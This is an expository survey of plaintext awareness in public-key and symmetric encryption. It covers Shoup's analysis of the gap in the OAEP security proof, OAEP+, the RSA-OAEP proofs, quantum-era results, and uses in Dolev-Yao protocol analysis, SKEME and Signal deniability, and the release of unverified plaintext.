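By 1998 there was a valid proof that OAEP met the 1994 definition and a valid proof that the 1998 definition implied IND-CCA2 security, but nobody had proved that OAEP met the 1998 definition. Bellare and colleagues listed OAEP among the schemes that "meet PA", their abbreviation for plaintext awareness, but proved nothing new about it. Shoup, who circulated his paper in 2000 and published it in 2001, pointed out that it was unclear which definition they meant. David Pointcheval, one of the four people behind the 1998 definition, later agreed, writing in *How to Encrypt Properly with RSA* (2002)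 that no one ever gave OAEP an extractor of the new kind.

Shoup traced what happens to the OAEP extractor when a challenge ciphertext is present, and showed that the missing proof would not be easy to supply. Let r\*, s\* and t\* be the values inside the challenge ciphertext y\*, and r, s and t those inside a ciphertext that the attacker submits for decryption. The extractor rebuilds a ciphertext from hash queries. If it had the challenger's queries G(r\*) and H(s\*) as well as the attacker's, it would answer correctly almost every time. But the reduction is meant to invert f, and r\* and s\* together with their hash values already determine the input that produced y\*. The attacker would therefore be no help to a reduction that needed those values to run.

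The extractor does not need H(s\*). If the attacker reuses s\*, it must change t\*, or it would be submitting the challenge itself. Changing t\* also changes r, so G(r) is a fresh random string. The padding is then almost certainly wrong, so the extractor can declare the ciphertext invalid. No similar argument covers G(r\*), because an attacker may be able to change s\* and t\* together so that r\* stays the same.

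### How the attack works

To do that, the attacker picks any nonzero string Δ as long as the message and computes:

- s = s\* ⊕ (Δ ‖ 0^k1)
- t = t\* ⊕ H(s\*) ⊕ H(s)

The recipient decrypts by computing r = t ⊕ H(s). The two copies of H(s) cancel, leaving t\* ⊕ H(s\*), which is r\*. The mask G(r\*) is therefore unchanged, and removing it from s gives the original padded message XORed with Δ. This doesn't change the zeros, so the ciphertext is valid and decrypts to x\* ⊕ Δ, where x\* is the secret message.

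The twelve-bit ciphertext from the previous section can serve as the challenge. It has s\* = 01100010 and t\* = 0101, with H(s\*) = 0011. Suppose the attacker knows s\* and t\*, picks Δ = 0100, and receives 1110 when it asks for H(s).

| | Challenge | Altered ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| s | 01100010 | 00100010 |
| H(s) | 0011 | 1110 |
| t | 0101 | 1000 |
| r = t ⊕ H(s) | 0110 | 0110 |
| s ⊕ G(r) | 10110000 | 11110000 |
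| Message | 1011 | 1111 |

The attacker queried H on s\* and s but never queried G. The extractor therefore has no value of r to use and rejects the altered ciphertext as invalid. The real decryption oracle returns 1111, and the attacker adds 0100 to get the secret message, 1011.

In this version the attacker arguably does know the message. It has t\* and H(s\*), so it could compute r\*, ask for G(r\*) and read x\*, but it does not make that query, which would reveal this to the extractor. An attacker that can find s\* and t\* has inverted f, so the example does not threaten OAEP with a sound f either. It does threaten the proof, because a reduction can obtain s\* from this attacker's hash queries but not t\*. The reduction therefore cannot use the attacker to invert f, even though the attacker has inverted it internally.

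### A permutation that would make OAEP insecure

Shoup then removed the assumption that the attacker knows t\*. A permutation is one-way if no efficient program can recover a random input from its output. A one-way trapdoor permutation f0 is XOR-malleable if anyone can turn f0(t) into f0(t ⊕ d) for a chosen string d, without knowing t. Shoup used such an f0 to define f(s ‖ t) = s ‖ f0(t). This f is also one-way, because inverting it requires inverting f0, but its output reveals s.

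Suppose that OAEP uses this f. The attacker reads s\* from the challenge, picks Δ, computes s and asks for H(s\*) and H(s). It does not know t\*, but it knows that t\* must change by H(s\*) ⊕ H(s), which is 1101 in the toy example. XOR-malleability lets it make that change inside f0. The result is a valid encryption of x\* ⊕ Δ, although the attacker knows only Δ and neither of the two messages. The decryption oracle then returns x\* ⊕ Δ, and the attacker XORs it with Δ to recover x\*. This version of OAEP would be IND-CPA secure and would meet the 1994 definition, even though anyone could alter its ciphertexts in a controlled way.

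No one knows whether XOR-malleable one-way trapdoor permutations exist, but Shoup pointed out that RSA is malleable under multiplication. RSA encrypts a as a^e mod N, and multiplying this by b^e mod N gives the encryption of ab. With N = 33 and e = 3, for example, 4 encrypts to 31. Multiplying 31 by 2^3 and reducing modulo 33 gives 17, the encryption of 8. If OAEP masked r by multiplying it by H(s) modulo N instead of using XOR, it would be insecure with a permutation that is presumably one-way. A general proof for OAEP should carry over to this variant, so the variant's insecurity strongly suggests that no general proof exists.

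Shoup turned the hint into a theorem by proving an oracle separation. He constructed an additional oracle, separate from the random oracle, that every program can consult. In its presence, XOR-malleable one-way trapdoor permutations exist, so OAEP is insecure for some one-way f. Most security reductions are "black-box", meaning that they use the attacker and the permutation only by feeding them inputs and reading their outputs. If a black-box reduction proved OAEP IND-CCA2 secure from one-wayness alone, it would also work in the presence of Shoup's oracle, where OAEP is insecure, so no such reduction can exist. The arguments in the 1994 and 1998 papers were all black-box, so patching could not have completed them.

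The separation does not show that anyone can attack OAEP with RSA. It also leaves open a proof that uses a special property of RSA or a stronger assumption about f. Shoup himself had already used a special property of RSA to give a proof for one kind of RSA key, and within a year Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto, Pointcheval and Jacques Stern gave a proof under a stronger assumption about f.

### OAEP+

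Shoup's other response was to change the scheme. The attack succeeds because the run of zeros is the same for every message, so an attacker can alter the message without disturbing it. OAEP+ replaces the zeros with a check value computed by a third hash function, H′, from both r and the message:

- s = (x ⊕ G(r)) ‖ H′(r ‖ x)

The remaining steps are the same as in OAEP. An attacker that keeps r\* and changes the message now needs a new check value, H′(r\* ‖ x\* ⊕ Δ). It can guess the value, with a 2^-k1 chance of success, or query H′ for it. That query contains the whole message, so the extractor can read it.

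The check value must depend on r. Shoup considered a simpler fix that hashes only the message, and he said in an early draft of his paper that it was secure, but Jean-Sébastien Coron found the mistake. The attacker in the IND-CCA2 game chooses both candidate messages, so it can compute both of their check values. It can then alter the challenge as if it contained m0, correct the check value to match, and submit the result to the decryption oracle. If the oracle accepts the ciphertext, the challenge contains m0.

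Extraction also takes less computation, because each query to H′ contains a complete r and x. The extractor can compute each query's matching ciphertext and store it in a table, so its total work grows in proportion to the number of queries. The final step of the reduction, which inverts f, must still try every combination of a G query and an H query.

### Proofs for RSA

RSA-OAEP, the version in the standards, needed a proof that used more than one-wayness. Shoup found one for the encryption exponent e = 3. In the attack the extractor has s, because the attacker must ask for H(s), but it lacks t. With RSA, the ciphertext satisfies

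(s · 2^k0 + t)^e ≡ y (mod N),

where s and t now stand for the numbers that those strings represent. Everything in this equation except t is known to the extractor. Don Coppersmith had published an algorithm that finds the solution efficiently provided it is smaller than N^(1/e). For a 1024-bit modulus and e = 3, that allows t to be up to 341 bits long, and OAEP's t has only 128. The extractor can therefore compute t without any query to G. For the popular exponent 65,537 the limit is less than 2, and the method fails. Coppersmith had regarded his algorithm as a reason to avoid exponent 3, and Shoup noted the irony that it now gave a reason to use it.

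Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2004), in *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, covered every exponent by re-examining what the attacker has to do. To benefit from G(r\*) without asking for it, the attacker must submit a ciphertext with r = r\*. Since r\* equals t\* ⊕ H(s\*), it is a random string that the attacker can match only by luck until it asks for H(s\*). Any attacker that gets past the extractor in this way must therefore have worked out s\* from the challenge ciphertext.

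They called a permutation partial-domain one-way if no efficient program can find s from f(s ‖ t). This is stronger than one-wayness, and the permutation in the attack fails it because its output contains s in the clear. They proved that OAEP is IND-CCA2 secure for every partial-domain one-way permutation. Their extractor works like the original one and gives wrong answers against the attack above. This doesn't break the proof, because by then the attacker has asked for H(s\*), and the reduction can read s\* from the list of queries.

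The 1994 extractor's error bound held for any f, but the new bound depends on a computational assumption about f. The 1998 definition also allows any number of overheard ciphertexts, while Fujisaki and colleagues used a restricted form that allows only one, the challenge. That form is enough for IND-CCA2 security, but because of the restriction, their proof does not show that OAEP is plaintext aware in the full 1998 sense.

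It remained to show that RSA is partial-domain one-way if it is one-way at all. Suppose that a program can find the leading part of an RSA input, everything except the last k0 bits. To invert a ciphertext X, pick a random number α and run the program on both X and X · α^e mod N. The input behind the second ciphertext is α times the input behind the first. Write the inputs as u · 2^k0 + v and u′ · 2^k0 + v′, where the program has found u and u′. Then

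αv − v′ ≡ (u′ − αu) · 2^k0 (mod N).

This is one linear equation with two unknowns, v and v′, both smaller than 2^k0. With k0 = 128 there are 2^256 possible pairs but about 2^1024 remainders modulo N, so for almost every α only one pair fits. A standard method for finding short vectors in a two-dimensional lattice (a regular grid of points) finds that pair quickly, and v supplies the missing part of the input that produced X.

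Bellare and Rogaway did not design OAEP with this argument in mind. Shoup wrote that RSA-OAEP is secure in the random oracle model "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

### What the proof guarantees in practice

The reduction in the repaired proof has a low success probability and a long running time. It runs the attacker twice and works only if both runs succeed, so an attacker with advantage ε yields a program that inverts RSA with probability of about ε²/4. An advantage of one in a thousand becomes a chance of one in four million. A more intricate version of the proof removes the factor of four. The reduction also has no way to identify which of the attacker's queries to H was s\*, so it has to try every pair of queries from the two runs. With 2^60 queries to each hash function and a 1024-bit modulus, this takes roughly 2^150 steps.

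Pointcheval pointed out that the theorem is useful only if inverting RSA takes much more than 2^150 steps, which by the factoring methods of 2002 required a modulus of more than 4096 bits. For a 1024-bit modulus, then the smallest recommended size, the proof guaranteed only that an attack would take about 2^40 steps, a small amount of computation even at the time. No attack that fast was known, but the proof could not rule one out. *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* (Boldyreva, 2009) still described the guaranteed level of security as "not very high" for practical parameters.

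Other schemes had better guarantees. Pointcheval recommended considering REACT, which he had designed with Okamoto. Its reduction takes time proportional to the number of queries and loses none of the attacker's success probability, though its ciphertext is somewhat longer. Fujisaki and colleagues concluded that one could still trust RSA-OAEP, but warned that other uses of OAEP needed more care because one-wayness alone does not make them secure. Their conclusion seems fair, since the proof gives good reason to think that RSA-OAEP has no structural flaw. However, the proof is little help in choosing a key length.

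### Quantum attackers

All these extractors read a list of the attacker's hash queries, but a quantum attacker can make queries in superposition, which leaves no such list. Measuring each query to record it would disturb the attacker's state, and the attacker might detect this. A proof published in 2016 avoided the problem by modifying OAEP so that the ciphertext included a further hash of s and t, from which the reduction could recover both values.

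Ebrahimi's *Post-quantum Security of Plain OAEP Transform* showed in 2022 that the extra hash is unnecessary. The proof uses Mark Zhandry's compressed oracle, which replaces the list of queries with a quantum record. The oracle holds a superposition of all possible functions in a private register, instead of choosing one random function at the start. Each query changes this register, which Zhandry found a way to store compactly as a superposition of databases of inputs and answers. The attacker cannot distinguish this oracle from an ordinary random one.

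The extractor searches the databases for G and H for a pair of entries that produces the submitted ciphertext and has the right padding, much as the classical extractor searches its lists. Searching a quantum database can alter it, so Ebrahimi replaced the real decryption program with the search step by step and proved that the disturbance at each step was too slight for the attacker to detect. Unmodified OAEP is therefore secure if f is partial-domain one-way against quantum attackers. This holds even in IND-qCCA, a stronger game than IND-CCA2, in which the attacker may submit superpositions of ciphertexts for decryption.

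This matters for OAEP with trapdoor functions other than RSA, because a large enough quantum computer could factor N and recover the RSA private key. NTRU, a finalist in the US competition for quantum-resistant encryption standards, had a variant that used OAEP, and its designers had listed the security of the unmodified scheme as an open question. Ebrahimi's proof restricted the relative lengths of the message, the random string and the redundancy. *New Proof for Plain OAEP* (Liao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) removed these restrictions, along with an error term of the order of q³/2^(n+k1), where q is the number of queries. That term was already around 2^-140 with 192-bit messages, 128 redundant bits and 2^60 queries, so the main gain is that the proof covers more choices of these lengths.

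These results establish security directly and do not define what it means for a quantum program to know a plaintext. Van Wier gives six such definitions in a chapter covering joint work with Ehsan Ebrahimi from 2022. The definitions adapt those from 2004, in which the extractor receives the creator's random coins. A quantum program may have no random coins, since it can produce random bits by measuring its own state, so the extractor instead gets access to the creator's internal quantum registers. The six definitions differ in whether the creator may submit one ciphertext or many for decryption, whether those ciphertexts may be in superposition, and whether the creator can eavesdrop.

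A quantum creator could arguably defeat any such definition by preparing a superposition of all messages, converting it into a superposition of their encryptions, and measuring the result. It would then hold a random valid ciphertext and no trace of the message. Van Wier replies that the usual way of running an encryption program on a quantum computer keeps the message next to the ciphertext, so measuring one fixes the other. Van Wier compares deliberately erasing the message to encrypting a message on an ordinary computer and then deleting it, which should not count as never having known it. The comparison is reasonable but inexact, because an extractor with an ordinary program's coins can rerun the program and recover a deleted message, whereas nobody can in general replay a quantum measurement and get the same outcome.

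Plaintext awareness with eavesdropping still raises IND-CPA security to IND-qCCA security if the definition lets the creator submit superpositions for decryption, but not if it allows only ordinary queries. Van Wier shows this with a scheme that is plaintext aware against ordinary decryption queries, even with eavesdropping, but is not IND-qCCA secure. Its decryption program responds to certain invalid ciphertexts with the value of a function f that has the private key as a hidden period, so that f(c) = f(c ⊕ key) for every c. An attacker limited to ordinary queries would need exponentially many of them to find the period, while an attacker that can query in superposition finds it quickly with an algorithm due to Daniel Simon.

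Eavesdropping is harder to define when the messages and ciphertexts are themselves quantum states. The 1998 definition uses a list of overheard ciphertexts to stop the creator from returning one as its own, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied onto a list. Van Wier runs a second experiment that estimates how often the creator would return an overheard ciphertext, and subtracts that from its success rate. Nobody knows whether any scheme meets the resulting definition. The proof that it implies security against chosen-ciphertext attacks covers only attackers that almost never submit the challenge itself.

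For OAEP, van Wier argues informally that Ebrahimi's decryption method gives an extractor that works against superposed queries when the creator cannot eavesdrop. The question is open when the creator can eavesdrop, because the extractor has no access to the hash queries used to make other people's ciphertexts.

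## Registered keys, and uses that need the adversary's knowledge itself

By 2003, plaintext awareness had lost much of its original purpose. Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup had published an efficient encryption scheme with a proof of IND-CCA2 security that needed no random oracle, and Amit Sahai had obtained the same security from very general assumptions. Herzog and colleagues called plaintext awareness "beautiful but controversial" because its definition required a random oracle and it had few new applications now that IND-CCA2 security was available by other means. To address these objections, they replaced the oracle with an authority that registers keys and applied plaintext awareness to the analysis of protocols.

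### How registration works

Each sender in this system has a key pair for sending as well as the usual pair for receiving. The sender registers the public sending key with the authority and proves in zero knowledge, through an interactive protocol like Blum's, that it holds the matching secret key.

The recipient's public key consists of two encryption keys, e1 and e2, and a random string σ. Call the sender's registered key e3 and its secret half d3. To encrypt a message, the sender:

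1. encrypts it separately under e1, e2 and e3, which gives c1, c2 and c3;
2. uses σ to compute π, a non-interactive proof that the three ciphertexts contain the same message;
3. sends c1, c2, c3 and π over an authenticated channel, which tells the recipient who sent them.

The recipient checks that the sender registered e3 and that π is valid. If both checks pass, the recipient decrypts c1. Otherwise, the recipient rejects the ciphertext.

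The sender can read any valid ciphertext it sends. It showed at registration that it holds d3, the key that decrypts c3, and π guarantees that c3 contains the same message the recipient will get by decrypting c1.

The extractor works the same way. Herzog and colleagues assume that the creator keeps every random bit, input and incoming message on a history tape. The extractor receives the tape as it stands at the end of registration, along with the ciphertext and the public keys. It rewinds the creator to the registration protocol and questions it repeatedly, as Blum's extractor questions a prover, to obtain d3. It then checks π and decrypts c3. If the creator sends a ciphertext in an honest user's name, the recipient detects the false name through the authenticated channel and rejects the ciphertext, so the extractor answers "invalid".

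### Proving possession and inferring knowledge

The OAEP extractor had to infer what the creator knew from the hash queries the creator made while building a ciphertext. With key registration, before any ciphertext exists, the authority tests whether the sender holds a secret key. π ties every later ciphertext to that key, so it no longer matters how the sender made the ciphertext. This also deals with overheard ciphertexts, which had exposed the gap in the 1994 definition. To pass on an altered version of someone else's message, an eavesdropper would have to supply a c3 containing the altered message, and could then read that message by decrypting c3.

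The two approaches can disagree about the same sender. Suppose a friend encrypts a message under the sender's registered key, using only public keys, and the sender forwards the result unread. Under registration, the sender counts as knowing the message because it could decrypt c3. An extractor that examined only the sender's behavior would find no trace of the message, because the friend did the encrypting. A sender might also erase d3 after registering and then forward such a ciphertext. It could no longer read the message but would still count as knowing it, because registration shows that the sender could once decrypt, and the model assumes that creators never forget.

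All of this depends on the authority's honesty. A dishonest authority could accept a key whose secret half the sender does not have, and nothing would then guarantee that the sender can read c3. However, IND-CCA2 security between an honest sender and an honest recipient survives even if the authority works for the attacker. The authority learns nothing about d3 from a zero-knowledge proof, and because the recipient has two keys, a reduction trying to break one can generate the other itself and use it to answer the attacker's decryption queries. This works because π guarantees that both keys give the same answer. The real recipient never needs the secret half of e2. A second reduction covers attackers who exploit the extra copy of the message under e3.

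Herzog and colleagues argued that an authority is a more natural third party than a random oracle. Certification authorities already check people's identities and keys, and a sender needs the authority only once but must query a random oracle for every ciphertext. However, each sender must complete the registration protocol alone and from beginning to end, ideally in person, because otherwise an attacker might relay messages between the authority and an honest user. Senders also lose some anonymity, though they can register several keys to limit this, or use an unregistered key and keep IND-CCA2 security without plaintext awareness. The scheme is also slow because it uses general-purpose methods to compute π.

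Chow, Franklin and Zhang's *Practical Dual-Receiver Encryption* removed most of the inefficiency. In dual-receiver encryption, two people can independently decrypt the same ciphertext, and in this scheme the sender is the second receiver. The construction uses a pairing, a function ê for which ê(g^a, g^b) = ê(g, g)^(ab). The recipient has the secret x1 and the public key u1 = g^x1, and the sender has x2 and u2 = g^x2. To encrypt M, the sender picks a random r and sends g^r along with M · ê(u1, u2)^r. The recipient computes ê(g^r, u2)^x1, and the sender can compute ê(g^r, u1)^x2. Both equal ê(g, g)^(r·x1·x2), the factor that masks M.

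A single masked message thus replaces the three ciphertexts, and a few extra values let anyone check that the whole is well formed. Senders and receivers can also use the same kind of key, which the 2003 scheme did not allow. Registration is unchanged, and the extractor still rewinds the creator to obtain its secret key.

### Justifying the Dolev-Yao model

Herzog and colleagues had in mind an application to the Dolev-Yao model, a simplified way of analysing protocols introduced by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. Messages in this model are symbolic expressions instead of strings of bits. An attacker that has collected a set S of messages can do only four things with them: join two messages into a pair, split a pair, encrypt a message under a known public key, and decrypt a ciphertext whose secret key it has. The closure of S is everything the attacker can build by repeating these steps. The rules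 are simple enough that software can check protocols automatically, and this has settled whether many particular protocols are correct. But real attackers can run any program they like, so it is unclear whether these results mean anything in practice.

Suppose Alice sends Bob a secret random number N, encrypted under his public key. Eve, a Dolev-Yao attacker, cannot produce an encryption of the pair (N, "Eve"), because she would need N first. A real attacker might be able to do so if the encryption were malleable. But if the encryption is plaintext-aware, an extractor could recover (N, "Eve") from the new ciphertext, so the attacker could have found N. That contradicts the assumption that Alice's ciphertext hides N.

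Herzog and colleagues extended this reasoning to every message outside the closure. They call an encryption scheme ideal if no efficient attacker who receives S as actual bit strings can produce a bit string for a message outside the closure, except with negligible probability. The proof starts from an attacker that does produce one and takes the message apart:

1. If both parts of a message are in the closure, so is the message. A message outside the closure must therefore have at least one part outside it.
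2. If the message is a pair, the attacker can split it. If it is a ciphertext, the attacker can run the plaintext extractor on it. Either way, the attacker obtains the part that lies outside the closure.
3. Repeating this leads to an indivisible item outside the closure, either a key or a random number.
4. If the item appears somewhere in S, the attacker has extracted a secret from the ciphertexts there, which breaks the encryption. If it does not, the attacker has guessed a random string, which has a negligible chance of success.

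The theorem requires everyone to register their keys with an honest authority. It also excludes key cycles, in which one key encrypts the secret half of a second key, and the second encrypts the secret half of the first, either directly or through other keys.

Herzog and colleagues did not know whether a weaker kind of encryption would be enough. There was reason to think it would, because step 2 uses the extractor only to decrypt ciphertexts that the attacker made, and a reduction in the IND-CCA2 game has a decryption oracle for that. Daniele Micciancio and Bogdan Warinschi proved a similar result from IND-CCA2 security the following year. Plaintext awareness gives an intuitive reason why real attackers obey the Dolev-Yao rules, but this application does not require it.

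### Deniable key exchange

Deniability is a better example. Two people who set up an encrypted conversation want to be sure of each other's identity, but they may not want to leave evidence that would convince an outsider they talked. Digital signatures are unsuitable because anyone can verify them. In *Deniable Authentication and Key Exchange*, Di Raimondo, Gennaro and Krawczyk (2006) studied SKEME, a protocol that authenticates the participants with encryption instead and is one of the foundations of the Internet Key Exchange standard. They described SKEME's deniability as possibly the first "natural" application that essentially requires plaintext awareness.

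Ostrev, in *Deniable encryption, authentication, and key exchange*, sets out a version of SKEME with three messages. It uses authentication tags, short strings that only someone with the right secret key can compute or check. Leaving out names and session numbers, the protocol is:

1. Alice sends g^x for a random x, and a fresh tag key kA encrypted under Bob's public key.
2. Bob decrypts kA. He sends g^y for a random y, a fresh tag key kB encrypted under Alice's public key, and a tag under kA on the two powers g^x and g^y.
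3. Alice decrypts kB and sends a tag under kB on the same two powers.

Both then compute the session key g^(xy). Alice's tag convinces Bob because only she could have decrypted kB. It proves nothing to a third party, because Bob chose kB and could have computed the tag himself.

That explanation assumes Bob follows the protocol. A dishonest Bob might send a ciphertext whose contents he does not know. If Alice then answered correctly, her answer could be evidence that she took part.

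IND-CCA2 security does not rule this out. The scheme described earlier stays IND-CCA2 secure when its public key includes an encryption of a random message. Suppose that message is a tag key k, and Alice's public key also includes f(k1), where k1 is the first half of k and f is a function that is infeasible to invert. The scheme is still IND-CCA2 secure. Suppose also that every tag reveals the first half of its key. Ostrev notes that tags can do this and still be unforgeable. Bob copies the ciphertext from Alice's public key and sends it to her as his encrypted tag key. Her reply contains k1, which anyone can check against f(k1). Bob could not have found k1 alone, so the reply shows that Alice took part.

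With plaintext-aware encryption, Bob must know the tag key in any valid ciphertext he makes, even if he doesn't follow the protocol. The proof builds a simulator, a program that produces everything Bob would see in a conversation with Alice without having her private key.

1. The simulator runs Bob's program with random coins that it has recorded.
2. It plays Alice's part in the first message by choosing x and kA and encrypting kA under Bob's public key.
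3. When Bob replies, the simulator checks his tag with kA, as Alice would.
4. The real Alice would now decrypt Bob's ciphertext. The simulator gives the ciphertext and Bob's random coins to the plaintext extractor, which returns kB.
5. The simulator computes Alice's tag with kB. It also computes the session key, since it chose x.

Anyone who could tell the simulated conversation from a real one could also tell the extractor from real decryption, which plaintext awareness rules out. So Bob could have produced all his evidence without Alice.

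The proof uses Bob's behaviour as evidence, under a 2004 definition in which the extractor receives the creator's random coins. The 2003 registration scheme would be awkward here because it needs authenticated channels. If Alice signed her ciphertexts to authenticate them, the signatures would be the kind of evidence that SKEME avoids.

In a proof of IND-CCA2 security, the extractor is part of a thought experiment, whereas deniability rests on the claim that Bob really could have forged the conversation. Fiedler and Janson, in *A Deniability Analysis of Signal's Initial Handshake PQXDH*, explain that the simulator must therefore be a program that someone could run, without tricks such as rewinding the adversary. Even then, the definition guarantees only that an extractor exists for each possible Bob, and a sceptical judge could ask whether the actual Bob had one. The judge must also become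 involved only after the conversation. If the judge had encrypted a tag key for Alice and given Bob the ciphertext to send, Alice's tag would convince the judge however good the encryption was.

Ostrev found a gap in the 2006 proof when trying to write it out in full. SKEME has many users, each with a key pair, but the definitions of plaintext awareness involve only one pair. The usual remedy is to replace the users' decryption oracles with extractors one at a time. To replace the first user's oracle, the proof treats everything else, including the program that generates the second user's keys, as a single ciphertext creator. The extractor for this creator receives all the creator's random coins, which determine the second user's private key. To replace the second user's oracle, the proof needs a creator that does not have that private key, but the creator now includes the first extractor,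 which has the coins used to generate the key.

Di Raimondo and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem with a stronger definition that also allows for overheard ciphertexts, but Ostrev thinks this does not help because it too has only one key pair. He instead defined a version of plaintext awareness for many users and proved that SKEME is deniable if its encryption meets it. It is not known whether the ordinary definition implies the new one. The objection leaves the idea of the proof intact, but it means that proving a scheme plaintext aware in the ordinary sense is not yet known to be enough to make SKEME deniable.

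The same reasoning applies to Signal, a widely used messaging app. In 2023 Signal adopted PQXDH as its new method for starting conversations. PQXDH adds a key encapsulation mechanism meant to resist quantum computers. Such a mechanism is a form of public-key encryption that sends a fresh random key instead of a chosen message. To show that Bob can deny a conversation, Fiedler and Janson needed a program that could fake his side of it against a dishonest Alice. The program lacks Bob's private key, so it has to extract the encapsulated key from Alice, which requires the mechanism to be plaintext aware.

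Signal's implementation does not have this property, so Fiedler and Janson's deniability proof does not cover the deployed app. A protocol can be deniable for other reasons, so this gap is not an attack. They also found a weakness unrelated to encryption. Bob signs a short-lived key in PQXDH, and anyone faking his side needs such a signature that the judge has not seen. PQXDH is as deniable as the protocol it replaced if the faker has that signature and the key encapsulation mechanism is plaintext-aware.

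Birkett and Dent cited SKEME to argue that plaintext awareness is useful in its own right, and mentioned a similar argument by Carmine Ventre and Ivan Visconti about commitments. They conceded that their own method of proving plaintext awareness cannot help prove IND-CCA2 security, because one of the method's conditions already implies that security. They still valued plaintext awareness for explaining why some schemes withstand chosen-ciphertext attacks. The deniability results support their case more strongly, because the conclusion there is about what Bob could have produced.

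### Ciphers that release plaintext early

In symmetric-key encryption, the sender and recipient share one secret key. Authenticated encryption adds a tag that lets the recipient detect tampering, and the recipient is supposed to withhold the decrypted message until the tag passes the check. But some devices have too little memory to hold the whole message, and some applications need the plaintext before the check is finished. Even a device that withholds the plaintext may leak information about it through error messages or timing. In 2014, Andreeva, Bogdanov and colleagues adapted plaintext awareness to this problem in *How to Securely Release Unverified Plaintext in Authenticated Encryption*.

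Their extractor has to imitate the decryption program without the secret key, the attacker's code or the attacker's random coins. They defined two notions. In the weaker one, the extractor receives the messages the attacker asked to have encrypted and the resulting ciphertexts. In the stronger one, it does not receive this record. The stronger notion is equivalent to requiring that an attacker cannot tell whether encryption and decryption use the same key or two unrelated ones.

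Counter mode, a common way to encrypt, shows how the weaker notion works. For a message M of one block, the sender computes C = F(IV) ⊕ M, where F is a scrambling function that depends on the secret key and IV is a starting value sent with the ciphertext. Suppose that the attacker may choose the starting value for encryption, as long as it never uses the same one twice:

1. The attacker picks a starting value N and any block C, and asks for the decryption. It receives M and computes M ⊕ C, which should equal F(N).
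2. It then asks for the encryption of another message M′ with starting value N. The true answer is M′ ⊕ F(N).

An extractor answering the first request would have to guess F(N), because nobody had yet encrypted anything with N. With 128-bit blocks, its chance of guessing correctly is 2^-128, so the attacker almost certainly notices the inconsistency, and counter mode fails the weaker notion in this setting.

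It passes if the encryption program picks the starting value at random. The attacker can no longer arrange for its chosen N to come up, so the extractor can answer the first request with a random block and keep later answers consistent with it. This departs from the original idea of plaintext awareness, because the attacker did not know what its ciphertext would decrypt to and the extractor invented an answer instead of finding one. The justification goes back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's view that random bits convey no knowledge. The symmetric notion requires only that decryption teach the attacker nothing, which is weaker than requiring the attacker to know the message already.

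Andreeva and colleagues found that several established ciphers, including GCM, CCM and OCB, fail even the weaker notion if a device releases plaintext before checking the tag. SIV passes only the weaker notion. Encode-then-Encipher, a slower design that processes the whole message at least twice, passes both. They also showed how to repair some ciphers that let the user choose the starting value. The encryption program uses a second secret key to convert the user's value into a random-looking one, which it sends with the ciphertext. The decryption program must use the value it receives, because recomputing it would bring the problem back.

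Two papers from 2025 re-examined what these definitions mean. Mennink and Talnikar (2025), in *PA1 Security on Release of Unverified Plaintext in Encrypt-then-MAC AE Schemes*, observed that the 2014 definitions leave too much to interpretation, because whether a cipher meets the weaker notion depends on its implementation. They refined both definitions and studied Encrypt-then-MAC, the standard construction that encrypts a message and then computes a tag on the ciphertext. Some of its implementations meet the refined weaker notion and others do not. They applied this result to Isap v2, a finalist in a US competition for ciphers suited to small devices.

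Marhuenda Beltrán and Khairallah (2025), in *On the Plaintext Awareness of AEAD Schemes*, then found a gap in Mennink and Talnikar's proof for a different construction, which computes the tag before encrypting. Their attack easily defeats the proof's extractor, but they restored the result with a new one. More seriously, they object that the weaker notion does not ensure that messages stay secret when unverified plaintext leaks. They argue that results based on it amount to security in a two-phase game, where the attacker sees no leaked plaintext after its first challenge. The 1994 definition was similarly limited because it supported only IND-CCA1 security.

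Marhuenda Beltrán and Khairallah conclude that the "meaning and relevance" of the weaker notion are in question. They are more confident in what the stronger notion implies. It keeps messages confidential even when unverified plaintext leaks, provided the scheme also has IND-CPA security and attackers who see that plaintext still cannot forge messages. But they suspect that the stronger notion is too strict for practical ciphers. Encode-then-Encipher, for example, meets their version of it only until an attacker forges a message.

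## The 2004 definition without random oracles

An ordinary hash function leaves no list of queries, so an extractor in the standard model needs some other record of how the creator made its ciphertext. In *Towards Plaintext-Aware Public-Key Encryption without Random Oracles*, Bellare and Palacio gave the extractor the creator's random coins, so it can rerun the creator and examine every intermediate value. They defined three notions of increasing strength, PA0, PA1 and PA2, none of which requires anyone to register a key, and proved that two existing schemes satisfy the first two. But the proofs rely on an assumption that is itself about knowledge, and cryptographers disagree about how convincing such proofs are.

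### Real and fake decryption

PA1 compares two experiments that differ only in how the creator's decryption queries get answered.

1. The experiment generates a key pair and runs the creator on the public key and a string of random coins.
2. The creator submits ciphertexts for decryption and can base each one on the answers so far.
3. In the real experiment, the recipient's decryption program answers with the help of the private key. In the fake experiment, the plaintext extractor answers. It has the public key, the submitted ciphertext and the creator's coins, and it remembers earlier queries.
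4. The creator stops and outputs a string. A third program, the distinguisher, reads the string and outputs 0 or 1.

The distinguisher D has the advantage

|Pr[D outputs 1 after the real experiment] − Pr[D outputs 1 after the fake experiment]|.

A scheme is PA1 if every efficient creator has an efficient extractor that keeps this advantage negligible for every efficient distinguisher. PA0 is the same condition for creators that make only one decryption query.

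Under the 1994 definition, the extractor failed if any of its answers differed from the decryption program's. The 2004 definition allows a wrong answer if nobody can tell from the creator's output. This still constrains the extractor, because a creator can encrypt its own message and report whether the right answer came back. Birkett mentions stricter versions, in which the creator's output with the extractor must be nearly or exactly identical in distribution to its output with the decryption program, but the theorem about IND-CCA2 security does not need them.

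### One extractor for each creator

The 2004 definition allows the extractor to depend on the creator, whereas the 1994 definition required a single extractor to work for every creator.

A universal extractor would have to find a message hidden in a creator's program, however thoroughly someone had scrambled it, but an extractor made for that creator can simply contain the message. This no longer works when the creator receives the scrambled program as an extra input. Nir Bitansky and colleagues proved in 2014 that extraction must fail for some inputs of this kind if a strong form of program obfuscation is possible.

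The definition requires only that a suitable extractor exist, so a proof of plaintext awareness need not show how to write one. The OAEP extractor, by contrast, is a short algorithm that anyone can run. A 2004-style proof may show that an attacker on one security game implies an attacker on another, without providing a way to construct the second from the first. The proof is still valid because the contradiction requires only that the second attacker exist.

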